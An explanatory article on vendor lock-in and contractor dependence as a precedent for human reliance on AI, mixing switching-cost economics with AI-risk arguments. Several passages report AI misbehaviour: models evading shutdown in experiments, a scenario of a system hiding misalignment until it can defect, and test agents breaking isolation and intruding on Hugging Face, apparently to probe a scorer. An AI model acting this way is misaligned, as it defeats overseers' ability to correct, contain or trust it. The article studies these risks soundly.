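# Vendor Lock-in and Dependence on Contractors as a Precedent for Reliance on AI

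## What vendor lock-in is, and the argument about AI that draws on it

Vendor lock-in occurs when switching suppliers would cost a customer so much that it stays with the one it has. It is a familiar problem in business software, outsourced computing and weapons maintenance. A buyer chooses freely among several bidders, then finds some years later that only one of them can still do the work at a price it can afford. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect the same to happen with AI systems. They argue that a system that works well becomes hard to remove, and would remain so even if it turned out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursued aims its developers and users did not intend.

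### Lock-in in a payroll office

Suppose a firm pays its staff through one vendor's payroll software, and a rival offers an equally good product for £80,000 a year. To move, the firm would have to transfer ten years of records, retrain its clerks, run both systems side by side for some months and put up with some wrong payslips. It values all of that at £60,000. This is the firm's switching cost, meaning everything a customer must spend or lose to change supplier. Over three years, moving to the rival would therefore cost £300,000, or £100,000 a year. The incumbent, or current supplier, can charge up to £100,000 a year and keep the customer, although its product is no better than the rival's.

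A party's outside option is the best result it can get if it ends the relationship. For the firm, that means moving to the rival and bearing all the costs of the move. Bargaining power is a party's ability to get terms it prefers, and it grows as the other side's outside option worsens. If the switching cost rose to £150,000, the incumbent could raise its price to £130,000 a year without improving anything. Economists have built formal models of this effect since the 1980s, and *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a paper on the political economy of responsible AI, bases its account of lock-in on these models.

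The firm depends on the vendor for several reasons. Switching would mean paying for migration and retraining. The vendor also has knowledge that the firm lacks, because over the years its consultants have written the firm's overtime rules and union agreements into the software, and nobody on the firm's staff could now reconstruct them. The accounts, the pension scheme and the time clocks all exchange data with the payroll software in its own format, so replacing it means altering the other three. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* (2026), a paper on AI and business software, describes similar reasons for lock-in to installed systems from vendors such as SAP and Oracle: proprietary customisation, money sunk in implementation and training, and working processes shaped around the vendor's.

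The vendor need not have acted in bad faith at any point. The firm added each rule and each connection because the software worked.

### The argument about AI

The argument about AI puts an AI system in the place of the payroll software. It has five steps:

1. A capable system does delegated work well whether or not it shares its users' aims.
2. Its users build their workflows on it and let alternatives and their own skills lapse.
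3. Removing it becomes costly.
4. Because of that cost, the users tolerate warning signs or grant the system more latitude.
5. The system uses the latitude for its own aims.

The writers who treat dependence as a danger mostly argue for only part of this chain, and they disagree about whether the danger requires the system to have its own aims.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, gives the fullest account of how dependence grows (steps 2 and 3). It argues that competition pushes even reluctant managers to let AI guide their decisions, because firms that refuse fall behind firms that don't. At first the systems write emails and handle administration; later they supervise departments and run supply chains too large for any person to follow. Meanwhile, people lose the skills they would need to take the work back. Hendrycks and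 colleagues compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense disruption, and write that "the cost of pressing the off switch grows more and more prohibitive". Authority passes to the machines through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. This is a forecast based on competitive pressure, and the passage gives no example of a firm or ministry that has already become fully dependent on AI.

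Skills may lapse even before AI systems are good enough to replace them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, call this anticipatory disinvestment. Once firms and workers expect a task to be automated, they have less reason to invest in training for it, and the resulting shortage of trained people makes automation more likely. The customer's outside option therefore gets worse while the customer is still free to leave. The firm in the payroll example can at least turn to a rival vendor that other customers keep in business, but a profession that stops training newcomers has no comparable way to maintain its skills.

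*Can't we just unplug it?* explains why people might put up with a dangerous system when removing it would do too much damage. The blog post grew out of a meeting at the British Foreign Office, where officials had asked its author the question in the title. It lists six properties that make a system hard to switch off. The system may gain power too fast for anyone to react, gain power too quietly for anyone to notice, have many redundant parts, be able to defend itself, spread, or be something people depend on, like a bank that is "too big to fail". Removing a system people depend on damages other things of value, which makes removal less attractive to everybody and gives the particular people who care about those things a reason to resist. The post therefore asks who the "we" in its title would be. Similarly, a finance director who wants to drop a payroll vendor can face resistance from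 the pensions office that relies on it. The author expected dependence to cause trouble sooner than the other five properties, and thought that emotional attachment to AI systems might matter as much as economic reliance.

Safety engineering offers a more exact account of step 4. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that engineers use to find hazards in safety-critical industries. The method treats an organisation and its machines as a control loop, in which a controller, here a human one, acts on a process, receives feedback about it and tries to keep it within safe limits. The analyst then looks for ways the loop can fail. In one failure scenario, the controllers see that they should take an AI system offline or restrict it, but are unwilling to. Their reasons may be economic (the system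 earns money), operational (a service would stop), political (powerful investors object) or psychological (the people in charge have staked their reputations on the project). In another, the controllers relax a safeguard after a quiet period because they take the absence of accidents as proof that they never needed it. The first scenario matches the part of step 4 in which people tolerate a warning, and the second matches the part in which they give the system more latitude. The scenarios are meant to help analysts look for hazards, and they don't include estimates of how often either failure happens.

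*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal right to stop a system, and physical access to the machines, yet be unable to act because it has no workable alternative. The paper adds that this outcome is "not inevitable". Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed transitions all make it easier to stop the system. A customer can therefore break the chain at step 2 by paying to maintain an alternative.

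*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) measures how often people stop harmful AI systems, though its figures bear only loosely on dependence. Two language models from different laboratories coded some 1,400 incidents of AI harm under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Perez notes that whoever profits from a system's continued operation may lack an incentive to interrupt it, and cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt's warning that shutdown may be "costly or impractical" where the stakes are high. But where a stop had been possible and did not happen, Perez looked for missing legal authority or technical capacity. He did not count the cases in which users could have stopped a system but kept it because they needed it.

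### Whether the system needs aims of its own

Step 1 assumes that if poor work leads to replacement, a system with aims of its own has as much reason to work well as a system without them, so users cannot tell the two apart by the quality of their work. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which a system behaves as intended during evaluation and conceals its misalignment until conditions favour defection, although they leave the problem of aligning AI outside their framework. A reader's comment beneath the blog post comes closest to the whole chain, but it is a story and offers no evidence. In it, people come to depend on many narrow AI systems, until shutting them down is unthinkable even if everyone agrees that there is a 1 percent chance of extinction. A more general system then emerges among the narrow ones, takes over their role and waits for a moment of weakness.

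Most writing on shutting down AI systems concerns a different obstacle, the system's own resistance. The usual argument is that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so systems with very different goals will tend to avoid being switched off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh self-preservation. He also finds the experimental evidence weak. In the most comprehensive experiment, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable models evaded shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to comply cut the rate to 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2 percent for its o3, but only to 72 percent for xAI's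 Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later removed the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was wanted.

Most of Thorstad's objections do not apply to steps 2 to 4 of the argument from dependence, which concern the users. In those steps, the reluctance of the people around a system is enough, and the system itself does not have to resist anything. His objections do apply to step 5, which requires a system that has its own aims and acts on them when it could do serious harm.

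In July 2026, the month after his paper, some 1,200 OpenAI agents under test found a way to communicate although they were meant to be isolated, as Perez recounts. About 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators thought that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Their developers did not intend this behavior, and it occurred outside any contrived puzzle, though it falls well short of a long-hidden plan. Hugging Face did not need the agents, so it had no reason to hesitate, and it detected and stopped the intrusion before learning its source.

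Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence without a scheming system or "any coordinated power-seeking". Economies and states have served human interests fairly well because they needed human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI systems take over those roles, the incentive to look after people weakens, and competition pushes aside anyone who holds back. Aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a loss of control without an outright seizure of power. On either view, the middle of the chain leads to a bad outcome even if steps 1 and 5 are false.

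### What a precedent from contracting can support

According to steps 2 to 4, customers let alternatives lapse, it then becomes expensive to leave, and they put up with conduct they would not have accepted at the start. Governments and companies have been customers of contractors and software vendors for decades, and their history can be evidence for or against each claim. Step 4, for example, looks weak if buyers who depend on a supplier still dismiss it at the first serious breach, and stronger if they renew its contract after repeated breaches.

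Such history cannot show whether an AI system is misaligned, or whether a misaligned one would do its work well in the meantime. A contractor's main aim, to be paid, is known. Evidence for steps 1 and 5 has to come from studying AI systems themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separating the evidence for each step throughout their analysis: "Evidence supporting one step does not automatically support the entire pathway." Even a well-documented finding about customers and contractors may not apply to AI, because a company and a single AI system differ in ways that critics of the analogy stress.

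### Dependence on a supplier and dependence on a system

One such difference already affects what "lock-in" means. An AI supplier is the company that provides an AI system, which consists of a model and the tools and access it works with. A customer can change models every few months and still be unable to leave the company. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on AI and human rights in the European Union, describes customers who have adapted their data, workflows, security processes and staff skills to one company's ecosystem. It also notes that several models that look like alternatives may all run on the same cloud provider. These customers are exposed to the company's prices and terms but are not tied to any particular model.

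Dependence on a particular AI system arises in the details of the work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes organisations that fit their development processes, tests and knowledge bases to specific models, and distinguishes this from being tied to a software platform or an infrastructure provider. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026), an economic model of AI markets, gives the example of a product built around one AI model's features or fine-tuning (extra training for a special task), which leaves its maker dependent on a single provider even though the market has many. It also notes that firms increasingly put routing software between their products and the models so that they can switch models at lower cost. *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* argues that dependence on AI infrastructure is less binding than dependence on business applications, because several providers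 offer comparable capabilities and the customer's code remains portable.

It is unclear how strongly customers are tied to AI suppliers today. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) says that accumulated chat history, and the personalisation built on it, make leaving a supplier harder. It finds signs of such barriers on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which their owners do not release for others to run, handled about 80 percent of the text there. They cost $1.86 per million tokens (the fragments of text by which suppliers bill), compared with $0.23 for open models, which reached about 90 percent of their performance. But changing models is comparatively easy on OpenRouter, so many of these users may have thought the extra performance was worth the money. The paper calls the barriers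 to switching "not insurmountable".

The five-step argument requires dependence on the system itself, because a misaligned model gains nothing from a company's hold on its customers if the company can replace the model overnight. Customers can also lose a system while keeping its supplier. In June 2026 the United States government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Full access returned on July 1. For almost three weeks, anyone who had built their work around one of those models had to manage without it, even though Anthropic was still their supplier.

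## Theory: how the cost of switching becomes a supplier's bargaining power

The most an incumbent such as the payroll vendor can charge is its rival's price plus the buyer's cost of switching. Suppose the incumbent and a rival can each do a job at a cost of *c*, the rival offers to do it for *c*, and switching costs the buyer *S*. Leaving then costs the buyer *c* + *S*, so the incumbent can charge any price up to that amount without losing the work.

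Whether the incumbent gets that much depends on how the two sides bargain. If the buyer stays, nobody has to spend *S*, and the price determines how they divide that saving. An incumbent that gets a share *b* of the saving charges *c* + *bS*. With *c* = 100 and *S* = 40, it charges 140 if it can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer (*b* = 1), and 120 if the two sides split the saving equally (*b* = 1/2).

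### Competition for the first contract

Locked-in customers are valuable, so suppliers compete to win them. In *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, Klemperer (1987) modelled two suppliers over two periods and found that they charge less in the first period than in the second, because customers won early bring in money later. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) give the idea in its simplest form in *Coordination and Lock-In*, a survey of this literature.

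Two suppliers with the same cost *c* compete for one buyer, who needs the same service in two periods and would incur a cost *S* to switch suppliers. Neither supplier can commit in advance to a second-period price, so whichever wins the first contract charges *c* + *S* in the second period. That later profit of *S* is worth *dS* today, where the discount factor *d* is the present value of one unit of money received in the second period. Each supplier would give up that much to win, so competition drives the first-period price down to *c* − *dS*.

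If *c* = 100, *S* = 40 and *d* = 1, the buyer pays 60 at first and 140 later, for a total of 200. It would pay the same total if switching were free. The supplier discounts the first price by the same 40 that it adds to the second, so anyone who saw only the second price would wrongly think the buyer was being exploited.

The full mark-up of 40 depends on the market lasting only two periods. Farrell and Klemperer also describe a market in which buyers stay for many periods and new suppliers can enter at any time. A rival that wins a locked-in buyer can then expect to lock that buyer in itself, so it bids below cost. Suppose suppliers value each period's profit at 0.9 of the previous period's, after allowing for interest and the chance that the buyer drops out. Newcomers then charge 64. Incumbents charge 104, the most they can, because a buyer who leaves pays 64 plus the switching cost of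 40. The switching cost now adds only 4 to the price in each later period. A buyer's bargaining position at renewal therefore depends partly on whether rivals still expect its business to last for many periods.

Economists disagree about whether switching costs raise prices overall. *Multi-Period Competition with Switching Costs* (Beggs and Klemperer, 1992) models a market that new buyers keep entering and some old ones keep leaving, and finds that switching costs raise prices and profits. This is partly because a supplier that must charge everyone the same price loses income from its old customers whenever it cuts the price to attract new ones. In the model in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (Farrell and Shapiro, 1988), the supplier with attached customers typically concentrates on serving them and leaves new buyers to its rival, so switching costs can make it easier for another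 firm to enter. Rhodes (2013) derived a condition that determines whether long-run prices rise or fall, and found an increase more likely in the short run. In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) thought that most models pointed to higher profits for suppliers, but saw little convincing empirical evidence either way.

### When the early discount falls short

Suppose now that the buyer and all the bidders expect a switching cost of 40, but it grows to 100 as the supplier connects its product to the buyer's other systems. The first price is still 60, but the second is 200. The buyer pays 260 in all and loses 60, the part of the switching cost that nobody expected.

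This result depends as much on the bidders' mistake as on the buyer's. If the bidders had foreseen a switching cost of 100, they would have cut the first price to zero, and even an unsuspecting buyer would have paid 0 and then 200. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that competition among far-sighted suppliers makes a buyer's short-sightedness irrelevant.

That conclusion holds only if the suppliers are equally efficient. Suppose both have costs of 100 in the first period, but one supplier's costs fall to 80 in the second while the other's stay at 100. The switching cost is again 40. In the second period, the lower-cost supplier can charge an existing customer 140, because its rival cannot go below 100. The higher-cost supplier can charge only 120. A buyer who anticipates this will sign with the lower-cost supplier only at a first price of 60 or less, and pays 200 in total. A buyer who compares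 only the first prices signs with it at 80 and pays 220.

The discount can also be too small when everyone has judged the switching cost correctly. A lone bidder has no reason to offer a discount. If the switching cost were 150, the first price would have to be −50, and a supplier that paid people to sign up would attract customers who took the money and left. Suppliers may then spend their expected profits on advertising instead, which doesn't benefit the buyer. Even a discount of the right size can distort what people buy. In Klemperer's example, when a printer is sold below cost and its ink is expensive, customers buy a better printer than they need and then use it too little.

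On this theory, lock-in costs buyers money mainly when few suppliers compete for the first contract, or when buyers and bidders misjudge how large the lock-in will become. A high price at renewal is weak evidence of harm unless one also knows what the buyer paid under the first contract.

Farrell and Klemperer point out that a supplier can exploit locked-in customers through low quality as well as high prices, and that fixing the price in advance helps little if the contract cannot specify quality. This matters for step 4 of the argument about AI, in which users tolerate warning signs.

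*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* formally models a company that supplies an AI system to a customer. The supplier decides how much to spend on preventing harm, and the customer decides how closely to monitor the system. Monitoring is useful only if the customer can act on what it finds, for example by leaving or obtaining compensation, and the paper assumes that a higher switching cost makes this harder. Customers who are more locked in therefore monitor less, and the supplier spends less on prevention because it faces less risk of exposure.

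In the paper's worked example, a customer with a high switching cost (9 on the model's scale) faces a 37 percent chance of harm. Reducing the switching cost to 1 lowers that chance to 27 percent. Adding strong independent audits lowers it to zero, because the supplier then prevents all harm whether or not the customer is watching. The numbers are illustrative, and the link between lock-in and weaker recourse is an assumption of the model. The example adds the possibility that people may miss warning signs because they have stopped looking for them, and so never decide whether to tolerate them.

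### Many bidders before the contract, one afterwards

The step from 40 to 100 in the example needs an explanation, since a careful buyer might be expected to foresee it. The economist Oliver Williamson argued that many firms may bid for a contract, but the winner then gains an advantage over the others because it controls assets suited to that particular job. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the buyer is negotiating with one supplier rather than choosing among many. Williamson called this change the "fundamental transformation".

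Some of these assets are visible from the start, such as a factory next to the customer's. Others build up during the work. Williamson's Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), gives the example of what people learn by doing a job. The payroll vendor's consultants, for instance, learn why each overtime rule is in the software. Bids and budgets leave this knowledge out because it does not yet exist when the contract is signed.

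Williamson thought that most people do what they have promised most of the time, and that most suppliers are not waiting for a chance to exploit their customers. Trouble comes when something unexpected happens, the contract does not cover it, and the stakes are high enough to make one side depart from the spirit of the agreement. On this view, a customer can learn little from years of good service about how a supplier will behave in a crisis.

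A relationship-specific investment is one that would lose much of its value if the relationship ended. Hold-up means demanding better terms after the other side has made such an investment. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) illustrate hold-up with a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. The press costs its owner $4,000 a day in capital and $1,500 a day to run, and a newspaper publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day to use it. Once the press is installed, the owner could earn only $1,000 a day, after running costs, by moving it elsewhere. The publisher can therefore cut its payment by up to $3,000 a day before the owner would do better to move the press. If a second publisher on the same site would pay $3,500 a day, the first could cut its payment by at most $2,000 a day.

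The press owner can hold up the publisher too. A newspaper has to come out every day, so the owner can claim breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more money. Such claims are hard to disprove in court. Even an open threat to remove the press, though illegal, is credible because a few days without printing would seriously damage the newspaper. Klein and colleagues suggest that this is why newspaper publishers usually own their presses, while book publishers, who can wait and can use any press in the country, usually don't. A supplier's bargaining power therefore depends on how long the customer can go without the service, as well as on what a replacement costs.

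Fear of hold-up is costly even if no hold-up occurs. Publishers pay for standby presses they would otherwise not need, and both sides avoid investments that would tie them to each other.

Klein and colleagues' best-known case illustrates how hard it is to prevent hold-up by contract. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year agreement to buy closed car bodies from Fisher Body. Fisher had to invest in specialised stamping machines, so General Motors promised to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher. That promise protected Fisher but exposed General Motors, so the contract also fixed the price at cost plus 17.6 percent, forbade Fisher to charge General Motors more than it charged other carmakers, and sent price disputes to arbitration. Demand for closed cars then grew far more than either company had expected. General Motors thought the formula now gave Fisher too much and complained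 that Fisher refused to build plants next to its own. By 1924 General Motors found the arrangement intolerable, and in 1926 it completed a merger with Fisher. Ronald Coase, whose 1937 essay began this line of research, later disputed this history and denied that Fisher had held General Motors up. Even if he is right, the clauses illustrate the difficulty, since each protection for one company gave the other a chance to take advantage.

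### Gaps in the contract

One party can hold up the other for better terms only because their contract doesn't cover every eventuality. Somebody has to decide what happens in the cases it leaves out. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart divide the rights over an asset into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. They define owning an asset as holding the residual rights to it.

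Suppose a new tax law requires changes to the payroll software that the contract does not mention. If the vendor owns the customised code, nobody else may alter it, so the vendor can set the price. If the firm owns the code and has the manuals, it can hire another programmer. Ownership therefore determines what the firm can do without the vendor's agreement, and so how large *S* is. Buyers of complex equipment face the same issue when they negotiate technical data rights, the legal right to the designs, source code and manuals needed to maintain what they have bought.

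Buyers should not always insist on owning everything, because when one side acquires the residual rights the other loses them, and Grossman and Hart show that this distorts the loser's decisions. Marginal Revolution's *Oliver Hart, Nobel Laureate* (2016) explains that their model assumes whoever owns an asset keeps a larger share of the gains from improving it. A vendor that had to hand over its code would therefore have less reason to improve it. Ownership should go to the side whose efforts add most to the asset's value, though Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* adds that dividing control among several owners is sometimes more efficient.

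The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a serious objection to the theory. They argued that two parties who can foresee what their dealings might be worth could write a contract that works as well as a complete one, even if they cannot describe the events in advance. According to the economics website VoxEU, this argument led Hart to leave the theory of residual control rights out of nearly all his later work. The argument challenges the claim that rational parties must leave gaps in their contracts. It does less to weaken the more modest claim that real contracts have gaps and that owners have the advantage when something happens that the contract does not cover.

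### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a more general account of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), defining one party's power over another as equal to the other's dependence on it. Dependence grows with how much a party wants what the other provides, and shrinks as it becomes easier to get the same thing elsewhere. Power is therefore a property of the relationship rather than of either party alone. A small contractor can have great power over a ministry that has no alternative supplier, but very little over a firm that has three similar suppliers.

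Emerson's definition also covers the supplier's dependence on the buyer, which the formula *c* + *bS* leaves out. Suppose losing the contract would cost the supplier *L*, because it would have to write off the staff training and premises it paid for to serve this one customer. The supplier would accept any price above *c* − *L*, while the buyer would still pay up to *c* + *S*. If the supplier gets a share *b* of the range between these two prices, the price is *c* − *L* + *b*(*S* + *L*). With *c* = 100, *S* = 40 and an equal split, a supplier with nothing to lose charges 120. One that would lose 40 charges 100, the same as if there were no lock-in. One that would lose 80 charges 80, so the buyer profits from the supplier's dependence.

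A large buyer can thus depend completely on its supplier and still get fair terms, provided that the supplier depends just as heavily on the buyer. But if the supplier wins other big customers, *L* falls and the price rises, even though the buyer's dependence has not changed.

Emerson also listed four ways the weaker party can restore the balance. It can learn to want the service less, find another source for it, give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, or join with others in its position so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. Hospitals use the last method when they negotiate jointly with a software vendor.

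### What restrains a supplier

A supplier that expects repeat business risks losing it by exploiting a customer. Suppose it earns 10 a year above its costs from a contented customer, and that a year's delay reduces the value of money by a tenth. An endless stream of such payments, starting next year, is worth 90 today. The supplier would risk losing it for a single gain of 100, but not for one of 60. Klein and colleagues think that most business agreements rest on this sort of calculation and few on the threat of legal action. They conclude that the gain from cheating is larger when a breach takes longer to discover and when the customer would find it more expensive to change suppliers. Lock-in therefore makes cheating more tempting, and the customer has to pay a higher premium to keep its supplier honest.

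The prospect of repeat business does not stop a supplier from cheating a customer if both sides know when the relationship will end. In the last year, the supplier has no future income from the customer to protect, so the customer will not trust it. The supplier then has nothing to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Klein and colleagues argue that reputation can solve this problem. A company with a valuable brand name loses by cheating even a departing customer, because other customers will pay less for its promises and a buyer will pay less for the company. Reputation restrains the supplier only to the extent that outsiders can learn what happened.

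Buyers can also pay to keep a second source, meaning another supplier able to do the same work. If this reduces the switching cost from 40 to 10, and the bidders know it, the buyer pays 90 and then 110. The total is still 200, and the buyer must also pay to maintain the second source. But in the example in which the switching cost grew unnoticed to 100, a second source that held it at 10 would have saved the buyer 60. A second source is therefore a form of insurance, and like other insurance it can look like waste and is easy to cancel after a few years without trouble.

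Finally, a buyer can choose a less specialised product at the outset. Williamson notes that designers can often make a good or service less specific to one relationship if the customer will accept somewhat worse performance. A payroll office could adopt the vendor's standard overtime rules instead of having its own written into the software. It would then depend less on the vendor, but its staff would work under rules that fit them less well.

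### A supplier that wants money

All these results assume that the supplier acts for profit. It charges no more than *c* + *S* because a higher price would lose it the contract. It offers a discount at the start because it expects to earn the money back, and it keeps its promises while its future income is worth more than what it could gain today by breaking them. A supplier that valued its position for another reason, such as access to a customer's data, might charge less than *c* + *S* for years, and anyone applying the formulas would wrongly conclude that it had little power.

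The models also assume that courts will eventually enforce contracts. Williamson follows the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn in treating a contract as a framework within which the parties settle most disputes themselves. The possibility of going to court still limits what either side can credibly threaten. The strength of that limit depends on how quickly courts act. Klein and colleagues cite the American company Westinghouse, which had cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later, the lawsuits were still undecided, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. Even so, those customers could sue a company that had money to pay them.

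## Statistical studies and surveys of buyers who stayed, switched or brought work back in-house

If nine in ten of a payroll vendor's customers renew their contracts, researchers can't tell from that rate alone whether the customers can't afford to leave or like the software. Econometricians distinguish two possible causes. One is state dependence, in which an earlier choice itself makes the same choice more likely later, as when a firm has trained its clerks on one product. The other is unobserved heterogeneity, meaning lasting differences between customers that the researcher cannot see. For example, one vendor may suit a firm's needs best, so the firm would choose it again even if switching were free.

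Only state dependence can amount to lock-in, but it can also arise when a customer is well served. A vendor that has learned a customer's peculiarities can make a better offer than a newcomer, which makes the customer hard to win away. To separate trapped customers from satisfied ones, a researcher needs something that changes how hard it is to leave without changing how good the supplier is.

### Federal mainframes and the machines already on site

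Computer purchases by the US government in the 1970s come close to providing this. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent Any (Measurable) Advantages* (Greenstein, 1990) studies the general-purpose mainframes that federal offices acquired between 1972 and 1983. Greenstein reconstructed the purchases by comparing successive inventories of government computers.

An office's installed base is the equipment it already has. Different vendors' machines were almost always incompatible, so an office that changed vendor had to convert its programs and retrain its staff. Officials typically estimated this cost and added it to a new vendor's bid. Agencies complained that the General Services Administration, which supervised large purchases, gave conversion costs too little weight and so caused "unnecessary switching". Critics replied that counting these costs too readily restricted competition.

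The raw figures show considerable loyalty to existing vendors. Offices whose existing systems all came from Honeywell made 84 percent of their new purchases from Honeywell. The figure was 73 percent for Sperry-Univac and 60 percent for Burroughs. It was only 56 percent for IBM, the largest computer company, although surveys of private companies regularly found that about 90 percent of IBM users stayed.

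Many people in government computing blamed IBM's poor showing on Jack Brooks, a congressman who oversaw federal purchasing. They believed he favoured other vendors and had IBM orders delayed. Greenstein tested a different explanation, that many IBM customers had nothing compatible to upgrade to.

His statistical model scores each of the five largest vendors for every purchase, based on what the office was buying (such as the size of the machine and whether it was for one dedicated task), which part of government was buying, and what equipment the office already had. The higher a vendor's score relative to the others, the more likely it is to win the purchase in the model. Greenstein found the weights for these factors that best fitted the actual choices in samples of 559 to 613 purchases.

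After these controls, having a vendor's system on site still strongly predicted buying from that vendor again. The advantage was much smaller for IBM until Greenstein accounted for which IBM machine the office had. Users of IBM's 1400 series, which dated from the early 1960s, could not easily move to the later 360 and 370 families, while users of a 360 or 370 could upgrade to a compatible machine.

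Greenstein's estimates imply a large difference for an office that otherwise liked all five vendors equally and whose newest system was two and a half years old. Counting only that system's presence, family and age, an incumbent other than IBM would win about 73 percent of the time. IBM would win about 67 percent of the time if the office had a 360 or 370, but about 16 percent if it had only other IBM machines, roughly what IBM could expect if the office had no system.

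This comparison partly separates lock-in from satisfaction. Both groups of offices were IBM customers, so a general liking for IBM should have kept both, and political hostility to IBM should have reduced its sales to both. The groups differed in whether they could keep their programs when they bought their next machine.

The groups may have differed in other ways. Offices with a 360 or 370 may have had the kind of work that IBM's later machines did best, or may have been happier with a newer computer. Greenstein had no measure of satisfaction, and he warns that the degree of lock-in "can never truly be identified" from choices of this kind. He also had to leave out offices that decided to buy nothing and offices that already used several vendors, which were probably the least dependent on any one of them. His data show who won each contract but not what the government would have paid another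 vendor.

Greenstein also found that whether a vendor had a system on site mattered a great deal, but the amount of money and computing capacity already committed to that vendor mattered little once IBM was treated separately. This counts against the idea that dependence deepens steadily with spending. Greenstein suggests that most of the switching cost may have been a one-time expense, such as setting up an operating system and training staff. If so, a customer would incur most of its lock-in early, and later purchases would add little.

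In *Lock-in and the Costs of Switching Mainframe Computer Vendors* (1997), Greenstein traces the cost of switching mainly to operating systems and application software, and argues that customers partly choose how dependent they become. Everyday decisions about how to write programs and maintain equipment affected the later cost of leaving, and far-sighted users knew this. In *Sole-Sourcing versus Competitive Bidding* (1995), he found that long experience with an incumbent was a factor in whether an agency invited competing bids or went to a single supplier, though the number of competing vendors and the value of the purchase mattered more.

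*The Effects of Compatibility on Buyer Behavior* applies a similar test to routers and switches, which direct traffic in computer networks, using purchases from 1996 to 1998. Its findings suggest that vendors have a strong incentive to offer a broad range of products. A customer that owns one vendor's routers may want switches that work well with them, so having sold one product can help the vendor sell another.

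### Mergers among American defence contractors

A buyer's alternatives also get worse when suppliers merge, even if the cost of switching to another supplier stays the same. In 1993 William Perry, then deputy secretary of defense, invited the heads of defence companies to dinner and urged them to merge because shrinking budgets could no longer support them all. Four large rounds of mergers followed between 1994 and 1997. The five largest contractors' share of defence contract spending rose from 21.7 percent in 1990 to 31.3 percent in 2000.

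Carril and Duggan (2020), in *The Impact of Industry Consolidation on Government Procurement*, used these mergers to study what happens when a buyer has fewer suppliers to choose from. They grouped 4.3 million contract actions (awards and later changes to them) from fiscal years 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets and calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for each. The index is the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares, so it equals 1 under a monopoly and 0.1 with ten equal suppliers. If two suppliers with 10 percent of the market each merge, their contribution rises from 0.01 + 0.01 to 0.04, raising the index by 0.02.

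Concentration can rise without a merger. A company may win more contracts because it has found a better way to make something, and officials may then stop looking elsewhere because they are satisfied. In a simple correlation, this would look like the effect of market power. Carril and Duggan therefore used only the increase in concentration that would be expected from combining the merging companies' earlier market shares. When Lockheed merged with Martin Marietta, for example, the concentration index for weapons should hardly have moved, because Martin Marietta had 20.68 percent of that market and Lockheed only 0.02 percent. In guided missiles, where the shares were 4.86 and 21.62 percent, it should have risen by about 0.02. If the mergers made a difference, purchasing should have changed more for missiles than for weapons.

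The government blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998, and the markets that merger would have affected most did not show the same changes. This makes it less likely that companies were simply merging wherever they expected competition to decline.

A merger of two suppliers that each had 10 percent of the market raised the share of money awarded without competition, or after only one bid, by 6.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 percent. The simple correlation between concentration and uncompetitive awards was only about an eighth as strong as this estimate. Carril and Duggan think part of the gap arises because uncompetitive awards attract new suppliers, which lowers concentration and hides the effect.

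The same hypothetical merger would also shift 5.1 percent of spending from fixed-price to cost-plus contracts, which had averaged about 15 percent of spending. Under a fixed-price contract the supplier covers any cost overrun, while under a cost-plus contract the government reimburses the supplier's costs and pays a fee on top. The estimate for contract type is less certain than the one for competition. When Carril and Duggan repeated the analysis with randomly invented mergers, 7.6 percent of them produced a statistical result at least as strong, compared with 4 percent for competition.

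They found no sign that the government paid more. Total spending fell in the markets where mergers had raised concentration, relative to the others. But spending is a poor measure of price, because the records do not show how many aircraft or missiles the government bought under each contract. Officials also changed and terminated contracts less often in the markets where concentration had risen, which suggests that haggling after the award did not become more costly.

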